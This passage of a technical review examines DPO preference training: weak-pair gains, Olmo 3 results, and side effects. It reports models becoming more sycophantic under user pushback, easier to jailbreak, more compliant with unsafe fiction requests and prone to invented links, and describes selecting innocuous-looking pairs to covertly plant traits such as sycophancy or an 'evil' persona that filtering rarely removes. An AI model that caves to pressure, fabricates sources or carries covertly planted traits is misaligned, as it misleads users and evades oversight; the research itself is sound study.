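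The gains in the right-hand column are three to seven times larger. This is probably due in part to the benchmarks themselves, since MATH is always in that column and rose by 8.7 to 11.4 points with all three datasets. Still, about 85% of the total gain from the best weak dataset came on benchmarks where the chosen generator was ahead of Tülu. "Weak data matches strong data" is therefore a fair description of the average, but the result doesn't show that a model can gain six points from responses worse than its own in every respect.

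Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs. In one, a student brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 24 students, a teacher and an aide, and everyone gets one. The 3B model correctly answers that 4 are left, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the chosen response gives more detail or explains its reasoning where the rejected one only states an answer. But the pairs didn't simply teach Tülu to write more, because the chosen responses were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777). This was partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

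The result also held under several changes to the method. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, gave 62.4. When training started from OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the weak pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own, more expensive preference data raised it to 54.8.

All the DPO runs divided each response's log-probability by its length and used a beta of 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, this is equivalent to a beta of roughly 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary DPO loss. These low values suit this purpose because the DPO optimum goes beyond the chosen distribution only when beta is low enough.

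Training on the best weak dataset made Tülu less safe. Its average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the contrast favored less safe responses, since the 3B Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones (57.6 against 71.1). This is plausible, and sycophancy may have spread from Olmo 3's data in a similar way, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 3B Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B one, and training on that pair still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0. Training on the Tülu 3 preference data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, caused the general decline.

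### Twenty-one pairs of generators

To find out how much the gap and the quality of the chosen response matter, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and built a dataset from each of the 21 pairs. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average scores.

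Tülu's gains rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 preference data fell on the same curve, although their developers had built them in a completely different way. Both those data and the best weak dataset had gaps beyond that point, which would explain why they did equally well. The one exception was the dataset with 1.5B chosen responses, which helped less than its gap predicted, probably because the 1.5B model was so much weaker than Tülu.

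To measure the effect of chosen quality, they took the best result for each chosen generator. Moving from a 1.5B to a 3B generator helped, but beyond that, where the generator was already about as good as Tülu, better chosen responses added very little. Taking the best result favours larger generators, since the 72B model can be paired with six models that supply rejected responses and the 1.5B model with only one. The larger generators still hardly did better despite having more chances at a high score, which makes the levelling-off more convincing.

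SFT behaved differently. It helped only when the generator was stronger than Tülu, and the gains kept growing with the generator's strength. But even SFT on the 72B model's responses did less for Tülu than DPO with 3B chosen responses. (Tülu's earlier SFT on stronger data may be part of the reason.)

Training on two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model, the strongest available, with rejected responses from the 32B or the 14B model. The same chosen responses helped when the rejected ones came from a model of 7B or smaller, so using the strongest model's responses as the chosen ones didn't guarantee a gain.

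In both harmful runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when both responses are far better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. A narrow gap between the chosen and rejected responses may also provide too little signal. Their data can't separate these explanations, because both datasets had strong rejected responses and narrow gaps.

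Training on weak pairs can also fail. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used responses from two ZeroSearch models, which are trained to answer questions by searching. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B model's responses over the 3B model's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. Curci and colleagues also report limits to the hypothesis when all the pairs come from the same two generators.

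Model size is only a rough guide to which response is better. In seven other datasets, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* compared the responses with known correct answers. In at least three-quarters of the pairs, both responses were right or both were wrong. In the remaining pairs, the larger model was correct 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about two-thirds of the time on reasoning tasks. The method evidently works despite many wrong labels, as long as the larger model is right more often overall.

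### Could any mild update have produced the gains?

A finished model is rarely at the optimum for a set of benchmarks, so a little more training on almost anything might change how it formats its answers and raise its average score by half a point. Choosing the best of several runs adds a bit more. The 8B model gained 0.4 and 0.6 points in two of the small tests, and these gains are small enough that such effects could explain them.

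The gains are also close in size to the noise in benchmark scores. *Olmo 3* measured how much scores vary when the same model is tested repeatedly. The standard deviation was 1.24 points for AlpacaEval, 0.88 for IFEval, and under 0.5 for most of the others that Geng and colleagues used. With noise of that size, the difference between two models' eight-benchmark averages has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so a gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because the evaluation settings differed and training adds noise of its own.

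The reversed pairs are more informative. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips the sign of the first DPO gradient exactly. For a small update, any benefit from the direction of the contrast should therefore turn into an equal loss, while a general benefit from mild training should stay the same. If d is the effect of the direction and g the general effect, the test on the model's own responses gives

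$$g+d=0.4,\qquad g-d=-0.7\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=0.55,\quad g=-0.15$$

So the general effect of training, if any, was slightly negative, and the direction of the contrast accounts for the whole gain. On the same noise estimate, the uncertainty in d is about 0.15, so d is unlikely to be zero. However, the effect of the reversal may not be perfectly symmetrical. A run with randomly assigned labels would have measured g directly, but the test didn't include one.

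The UltraFeedback test had no reversed control, and Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and beta. Choosing the best of eight equally good runs could add about 0.3 points by chance, so the 8B model's gain of 0.6 is weak evidence by itself.

The 21 generator pairs are the best evidence against the objection. All used the same starting model, prompts and range of training settings, yet the results ranged from a loss to gains of several points, and mostly improved as the gap between the two generators grew. If any mild update were enough, preferring the 72B model's responses to the 32B model's should have helped, but it didn't.

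### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting data points into two classes. Each data point x is a random list of d numbers. Its correct label depends on which side of a boundary it lies, and a vector θ* sets the boundary's orientation. A model is also a vector, and its error rate is its angle to θ* divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° from θ*, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

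Both teachers label each point. Training makes the better teacher's label y_c more likely and the worse teacher's label y_r less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

The argument has four steps.

1. When the teachers agree, y_c − y_r is zero and the student learns nothing from that point. Mistakes that both teachers make therefore cancel.
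2. Averaged over all points, training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, each scaled to length 1.
3. Part of that difference points towards the truth. Its length is cos 54° − cos 72°, or 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are.
4. The rest consists of errors that the teachers don't share. These do the most harm if they line up with the student's own error and make it worse. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this rarely happens.

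Writing α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the student's and teachers' angles to the truth, e₀ for the student's error and e_Δ for the difference between the teachers' errors, the student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve the 80% student.

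The guaranteed improvement may be tiny, though. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, their difference has a component of 0.28 towards the truth and about 1.25 in useless directions. Moving the student along this difference raises its accuracy at first, but then the useless component starts to lower it. Even stopping at the best point raises accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. Going twice that far loses the whole gain, and continuing indefinitely lowers accuracy to 57%, below both teachers.

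The result changes if the teachers make similar mistakes. If their errors point in exactly the same direction, but remain unrelated to the student's errors, most of the useless part cancels and the best possible accuracy is 87.4%. This may be a good reason to take both generators from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did. None of their weak datasets mixes families, so we can't tell from them whether using one family matters.

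The theorem leaves out much of what happens in a language model:

- Its loss has neither DPO's weight nor a reference model, so training never slows down by itself. The student has to stop at the right time, and the formula for that time requires knowing the truth.
- The student sees fresh data at every step and only picks one of two labels, so nothing corresponds to writing a response.
- The random teachers have errors unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many errors. This does no harm if both generators share the student's error equally, but if the better one shares more of it, training can strengthen that error.
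- The expected improvement keeps growing with the gap, whereas the real gains levelled off.

The warning about stopping does apply here. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from a subset of their roughly 265,000 pairs than from all of them. *Olmo 3* reports that some scores peaked after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so it treats dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Olmo 3: imitation fails and contrast works

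The same method has since spread to models that reason at length before answering. Lee and colleagues report that the hypothesis also holds for reasoning traces from small models, and *Olmo 3* describes a training stage built on it. The 7B model had already gone through SFT on traces from strong reasoning models. Its DPO stage used 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Only the chosen responses were filtered, because a mistake in a rejected response may make a useful contrast.

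They compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 90.6 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 90.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
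| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.0 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 90.9 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 89.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven, including every mathematics and coding score, and lowered MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. Most of the changes are far larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. DPO also made the model more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's answers more consistent.

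This is strong evidence that DPO can work where imitation fails, but it doesn't test chosen responses that are no better than the model's own. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, outscored the starting model on every benchmark, by 13 points on average. The developers conjecture that SFT failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen. But a perfect copy of Qwen3 32B would have been much better than the starting model. The drop after SFT shows that this run didn't produce such a copy, perhaps because of its settings or because a 7B model can't reproduce a 32B model's reasoning. The chosen responses therefore meet only half of the hypothesis's condition, since SFT on them hurts the model but their quality isn't low.

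One result for the larger, 32B version of Olmo 3 fits the hypothesis better. On PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, that model scored 33.1 before DPO and 37.0 after, although Qwen3 32B scores 30.7.

The developers also tested reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it. After SFT, the 7B model averaged 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. They evaluated each model only once, so differences of less than a point are uncertain.

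Their work on a version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning is closer to a controlled test of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. They tried to improve an older preference dataset by using better generators and a better judge, but the average score barely changed (55.4 against 55.5). They concluded that nearly all the responses were now good, which left little contrast. Including some responses from weak models for every prompt raised the average to 56.3. Always rejecting the worst response then raised it to 57.4. This step changed only which response was rejected, so the 1.1-point gain can't have come from better chosen responses.

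### The same data in another model

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a second use of the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. At first, DPO on these pairs made the model less accurate, even though training ran without visible problems.

The developers traced this to load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the experts. They had set it up for the much higher learning rates of earlier training stages. During DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO on the same data raised the average of twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. A DPO run can therefore fail because of the training set-up, even when the pairs contain a useful contrast.

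Instella-MoE did share one weakness with Olmo 3. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 81.5 to 77.1, almost the same drop as in the 7B Olmo model. The score fell even though one of the generators, Qwen3 32B, follows instructions far better than the other, Qwen3 0.6B, with IFEval scores of 87.4 and 62.3. Even a 25-point gap between the generators on a skill doesn't guarantee that the model will get better at it.

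## What does the contrast teach that imitation does not?

DPO moves a model along every systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, including differences that nobody intended. A larger model's responses may be more accurate than a smaller model's, but they may also be longer, or come from a model that gives in more easily when a user objects. The label records only which response was chosen, so the loss can't separate these differences. The clearest case is sycophancy, which grew during DPO on pairs that contained no example of it. On reasoning tasks, contrast has also improved a model where imitation made it worse, though what the model learned is much less clear.

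### How weak differences add up

A difference too small to notice when reading individual pairs can still steer training. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards some habit by 0.01 on average, in arbitrary units, but the pushes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A single pair then favours the habit 50.4% of the time. Over 125,000 pairs, the average pushes add up to 1,250, while the random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a typical error of about 350. The dataset as a whole therefore clearly favours the habit.

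Weak tendencies add up in SFT too, but SFT also trains on everything the two responses have in common. In DPO, what they share cancels out, so a slight difference between them makes up a larger part of the training signal.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, turned this effect into a method for choosing training data. They start with a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "You really love owls", and score every pair in an ordinary preference dataset:

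$$\Delta=\big[\log\pi(y_c\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

A pair's score is positive if the instruction makes the model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. The method removes pairs that are openly about the target behaviour, keeps the highest-scoring of the rest, and trains a model on them without the instruction. The model should then behave as if it had received the instruction.

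Syla and Li (2026) explain why in their notes on a lecture about this work. The log-probability of a response is well approximated by the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together. Pairs with positive scores therefore push the model in roughly the same direction as the instruction would.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed this with DPO. Pairs selected with a sycophantic or an "evil" system prompt strengthened the matching trait more than a random subset did, and the effect carried over to different models. The labels alone may be enough to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a judge model with a favourite animal can pass on this preference by ranking number sequences.

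### Sycophancy from pairs that don't show it

In those experiments, the researchers planted the trait on purpose. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues studied sycophancy that nobody had deliberately planted. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each correct answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is how often a model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such challenges.

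The 7B Olmo 3 model that answers without long reasoning had a rate of 12.5% before its DPO stage and 31.6% after it. About half of the 260,000 pairs in that stage combined a chosen response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The rate was 38.1% after training on the Qwen pairs alone and 21.1% after training on the judged pairs alone.

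Blank and colleagues then tried other pairs of generators. The table shows some of the results, with each generator's own sycophancy rate in brackets:

| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3) | 13.8 |
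| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | 0.6 |

The model became more sycophantic when Qwen3 4B generated the chosen responses than when Llama 3.1 8B did, because Qwen3 4B is eleven times as sycophantic as the model it was paired with, while for Llama 3.1 8B this ratio is less than two. If the model had simply copied the chosen generator, Llama 3.1 8B should have made it far more sycophantic than Qwen3 4B did. Across 15 pairings, the logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate. This fits the ratio in the DPO optimum, as does the finding that the Qwen pairs made the model almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B itself.

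The ratio doesn't explain every result. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its responses over the 4B model's doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate, and reversing the pair halved it. A simpler rule, that preferring the larger model raises sycophancy and preferring the smaller one lowers it, predicts the direction correctly in 14 of the 16 published runs, as many as the ratio does. This rule fails instead on the two OLMo 2 models, where the smaller one is more sycophantic. The ratio may therefore partly reflect some other difference between large and small models.

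SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate only to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, even though its learning rate was five times as high. Six other losses that use both responses raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%. For two of these, many of the trained models' second answers were unreadable, so their exact rates mean little. The larger increase therefore depends on using the rejected responses, but not on the details of DPO.

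Sycophantic examples don't explain the result. Only 4% of the pairs have conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. A judge model rated 5.9% of the chosen responses as agreeing with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the pairs discourage agreeing with false claims.

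But the model already had this weakness before DPO. When the challenge named a specific wrong option ("No, the answer is B"), the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. DPO made it give in to vaguer objections too. Some of those are also orders ("Correct yourself immediately"), so part of the increase could be greater obedience, which the pairs may well reward. The reversed pairs removed sycophancy, but they also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

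Filtering hardly reduced the sycophancy, even when Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000 of the pairs whose internal representations pointed most strongly towards the change in behaviour. This is less surprising given how sycophancy grows with the amount of data. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 14.3%, 50,000 produced 27.3%, and 75,000 produced 31.1%, as much as the full dataset, so a filter that leaves 200,000 pairs has to find nearly all the harmful ones. The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that standard filtering methods also did no better than random removal for most of the behaviours that Olmo learned from SFT, so the problem isn't peculiar to contrast.

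Changing the generators worked better. Tülu 3's own preference data, which come from a judged pool of models, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while the same prompts with responses from the Qwen pair raised it to 27.0%. A varied pool makes it less likely that one model's habits separate all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones.

### Predicting the side effects

Some unintended lessons are visible in the data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues looked for them in Dolci, the preference data for the same Olmo 3 model, in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each group of related features, they measured how much more often it appeared in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on the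 pairs and checked which features became more common in its writing.

The differences in the data predicted the changes in the model well, with an R² of 0.9. For changes limited to particular kinds of prompts, many of which make up only about 0.1% of the data, the R² was 0.58. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves on unfamiliar requests.

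Some of the changes were harmful. After DPO, the model complied with more unsafe requests, particularly those presented as fiction. It also added more links when users asked about sensitive topics, and *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, says these links were almost always invented. A stranger cluster of prompts asked for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and DPO made the model more likely to write such stories. Ai2, which made Dolci, notes that few researchers would think to test for this in advance.

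These examples show that DPO produces side effects, but not that imitation would have avoided them. A model could learn to write fish stories just by copying the chosen responses. Comparing the model before and after DPO doesn't show how much the rejected responses added.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the question more directly by planting a behaviour in the training data. They added mentions of goblins to the responses for 5% of the SFT prompts and to the chosen responses for 5% of the DPO prompts, with ordinary rejected responses. The setup resembles the earlier example of a stock phrase that appears almost only in the chosen responses. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. The SFT stage also contributed, so DPO may not explain the whole effect.

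Goodfire also reports that DPO on Dolci left sycophancy roughly unchanged overall, but made the model more likely to praise nonsensical physics theories. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found that Tülu 3 became much more sycophantic when they trained it on Dolci (11.4% to 28.6%). The likely explanation is that praising a user's theory and abandoning a correct answer are different habits, and a dataset can change one without the other. The choice of model probably isn't the reason, because Tülu 3 is also built on Llama-3.1-8B.

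### What do pairs of reasoning traces teach?

Reasoning tasks can test whether the contrast teaches the intended lesson. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on solutions to 16,500 mathematics problems. In one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, and the chosen ones had correct answers while the rejected ones had wrong answers. In the other, they always chose s1-7B's solution over s1-3B's, without checking whether the answers were correct.

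SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions improved it. DPO improved it by similar amounts on both datasets. The gain from SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions shows that the SFT set-up could work. The comparison in Olmo 3, where SFT lowered every score, had no such control.

The s1-7B solutions were also weak compared with Nemotron-8B's. Over the seven mathematics benchmarks in the study, s1-7B averages 51.4 and Nemotron-8B averages 71.1. s1-7B is ahead only on GSM8K. This makes the experiment a better test of the delta learning hypothesis than the Olmo 3 comparison, in which a stronger model generated the chosen responses.

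Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected generator and tried six chosen generators. The table gives each one's own results and how far its solutions beat those of s1-3B on step coherence, a judge's 1-to-5 rating of whether each step follows from the last:

| Chosen generator | Own maths average | Own TheoremQA score | Step-coherence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 0.96 |
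| s1-14B | 61.7 | 58.6 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-4B | 70.5 | 55.9 | 1.77 |
| Nemotron-8B | 71.1 | 55.6 | 2.01 |
| s1-32B | 72.5 | 65.9 | 2.00 |
| Nemotron-49B | 74.0 | 63.2 | 2.08 |

Stronger chosen generators barely changed the trained model's mathematics scores but improved its results in science and coding. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider gap between chosen and rejected solutions. But they kept the rejected generator fixed, so the gap widened only because the chosen solutions got better. The stronger generators also tend to be better at science, as their scores on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, suggest. To isolate the effect of the gap, Lee and colleagues would have had to vary the rejected generator as well. Pan and colleagues' first series of datasets had the same problem.

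#### Do correct answers matter?

The study's most surprising result is that training improved mathematics scores even when the preferred solution was wrong. Lee and colleagues took solutions from a single generator, Nemotron-4B, and built four kinds of pairs from the same 3,500 problems: a correct solution preferred to a wrong one, correct to correct, wrong to wrong, and wrong to correct. All four raised the mathematics average above the starting model's 71.1. Correct over wrong did best, at 73.0, and wrong over wrong did worst, at 71.9. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the final answer.

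That conclusion doesn't follow from these pairs. When one model writes two solutions that are both correct or both wrong, and the chosen one is picked at random, the chosen and rejected solutions have the same distribution. Neither is more likely to contain better reasoning, and at the DPO optimum the model doesn't change. Lee and colleagues mention no rule for choosing between such solutions, so the contrast can't explain those gains. And if DPO had learned much from the contrast between correct and wrong solutions, training the model to prefer the wrong ones should have lowered the score.

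The gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points are not much larger than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and two of the seven benchmarks have only 30 problems each, although they averaged 16 attempts per problem. Treating every answer as an independent coin toss gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for one model's average and 1.0 for the difference between two models. The error from sampling answers is at most this large, because a model gets some problems right or wrong nearly every time, but training adds further noise.

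The fact that all four gains are positive is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share one baseline. If the starting model scored half a point too low by chance, every gain is overstated by half a point. Lee and colleagues also picked the best-performing checkpoint before training converged, which favours the trained models. In science, the four results range from 56.6 to 57.3, while the starting model's two scores average about 56.7.

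#### Choosing 5,000 pairs

The results from the larger generator gap are more convincing. Lee and colleagues paired solutions from s1-32B and s1-3B and selected the pairs that differed most on one aspect of reasoning at a time. On the four hardest mathematics benchmarks, training on 5,000 selected pairs gave results within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. The starting model averages 56.4% on these benchmarks and s1-32B averages 56.6%, so the trained model ended more than three points above both. That gain is too large to explain by noise in the same way, especially since several subsets gave similar results.

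Step coherence was the most reliable way to select pairs, but it may not be what the model learns. Selecting 1,000 pairs by strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan, gives a set that overlaps by 87.1% with the one selected by step coherence. Lee and colleagues also don't compare the selected pairs with 5,000 random ones. Geng and colleagues found that part of their dataset often worked as well as the whole, so performance may not have dropped simply because fewer pairs were enough.

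### Pairs that differ in only a few words

If DPO learns from every difference between the chosen and rejected responses, the obvious remedy is to remove the unwanted differences. Larger models write longer responses, so *Olmo 3* kept only chat pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. A more thorough approach is to create one response by editing the other.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then improved each answer while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. A second dataset kept the same rejected responses, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen ones from scratch. For a third, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two responses written by Llama. For a fourth, the researchers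 used UltraFeedback's existing labels to choose between two responses written by other models.

They evaluated the results on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in score over 18 passes through the data, on the August 2024 version of the benchmark. APO-zero is their own loss, which separately pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down:

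| Chosen and rejected responses | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's original | +0.9 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new response over Llama's | +2.7 | −4.4 | −12.0 |
| Two Llama responses, judged | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Two responses from other models, judged | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both use the same rejected responses, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both. Imitation worked better with the new responses, but DPO worked much better with the revisions. The new responses probably differed from Llama's in many ways that had nothing to do with quality, and DPO exaggerated those differences too. The DPO optimum predicts this overshoot when the rejected responses are old samples from the model itself and beta is low (here, 0.1).

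These results don't show that minimal edits are the best data for DPO. With DPO, the revised pairs did no better than either set of judged pairs, and on the June version of the benchmark they did worse than the judged Llama pairs (−1.7 against +0.6). They did clearly better only with APO-zero. Scores also typically varied by one or two points between checkpoints of the same run. The revisions weren't much closer to the originals than a second Llama response would have been. The two responses in a revised pair shared 43% of their vocabulary on average, compared with 39% for the judged Llama pairs.

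*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made the opposite edit, from correct to incorrect. The model solved a mathematics problem, then introduced a small mistake into each step of a correct solution, such as a wrong number or a missing term. Each edit changed about ten tokens. DPO then trained the model to prefer the correct step to the incorrect one, given the same earlier steps. Training on such similar responses risks likelihood displacement, so Xu and colleagues added an SFT term that applies only when the correct response's probability falls below its starting value.

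Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 52.2 on MATH before training. Training on the edited pairs raised this to about 58, as did training on ordinary pairs of correct and wrong solutions, and using both raised it to 59.9. So training against a few wrong tokens per step helped about as much as training against complete wrong solutions, and it didn't require a stronger model to write either the chosen or the rejected responses. The SFT term added only about 0.3 points on average.

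There is also some evidence that the model learned to avoid the planted types of mistake. When GPT-4o sorted the model's remaining mistakes by type, training on the combined pairs had reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, while training on ordinary pairs had not. But planting mostly one type of mistake instead of a mixture changed the MATH score by little more than a point. Xu and colleagues don't report whether training on one type mainly prevents that type, which would show how narrowly the contrast works.

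*DCRM* selects existing pairs with few incidental differences. This avoids the work of editing, but it depends on a score to identify which differences are useful.

### Which studies go beyond imitation?

The studies meet different versions of the claim that contrast teaches more than imitation:

| Study | DPO beats SFT on the same chosen responses | Trained model surpasses the chosen responses | Model acquires behaviour they don't display |
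|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, different generators | Yes, with s1-7B | Yes, on hard mathematics | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, one generator | Not tested | Unclear; the gains may be noise | Not tested |
| Blank and colleagues | DPO transfers more sycophancy | The model becomes more sycophantic than the chosen generator | Largely |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly no; it becomes more frequent |
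| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Depends on the pairs | No; GPT-4 Turbo stays ahead | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Not tested | No; the chosen solutions are already correct | Not tested |

Only Lee and colleagues' comparison of different generators shows an *improvement* that imitation can't explain, and even there the claim that the model surpasses the generator is about benchmark scores, not individual solutions. Blank and colleagues have the strongest evidence of behaviour missing from the chosen responses. But as the table notes, their model already gave in to some users before DPO, so the contrast may have strengthened an existing tendency rather than taught a new one.

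## Why do studies disagree about chosen quality and the gap?

Two teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most, while Geng and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters once the response is at least as good as the model's own, provided the gap between chosen and rejected responses is wide enough. Differences in labelling, tuning and benchmarks explain much of this disagreement, but they don't explain a newer finding by Curci and colleagues that pairs from only two generators often fail to improve a model at all.

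### One starting model, two designs

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 41,633 from UltraFeedback; 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 | Up to 264,806 from Tülu 3; 100,000 for the 21 generator pairs |
| Responses | Five per prompt from several models, ranked prompt by prompt | One generator for all chosen responses, a smaller one for all rejected |
| Quality score | 27B reward model, for every response | GPT-4o, 1 to 5, averaged over 10,000 responses per generator |
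| Chosen quality relative to the starting model | Not measured | From 11.4 benchmark points below to well above |
| Main outcome | LC-AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| Loss | Standard DPO | DPO with log-probabilities divided by length |
| Beta | 0.1 | 5 or 10, roughly 0.007 or 0.014 on the standard scale |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, tuned for each dataset |
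| Training | Two passes, about 2,600 steps on UltraFeedback | One pass, about 3,100 to 8,300 steps |
| Seeds | Average of three | Best of five for the best dataset |

The two teams probably covered different ranges of chosen quality, but that can't be the whole explanation. Pan and colleagues didn't score the starting model's own responses, so we can't tell from their reward scores which chosen responses were better than the model's own. SFT on their best responses nearly tripled the model's chat score, so at least those were far better. Geng and colleagues deliberately included chosen responses that were worse than the model's own. But they also tried generators far stronger than the model and found that these added little, while Pan and colleagues found large gains in that same range.

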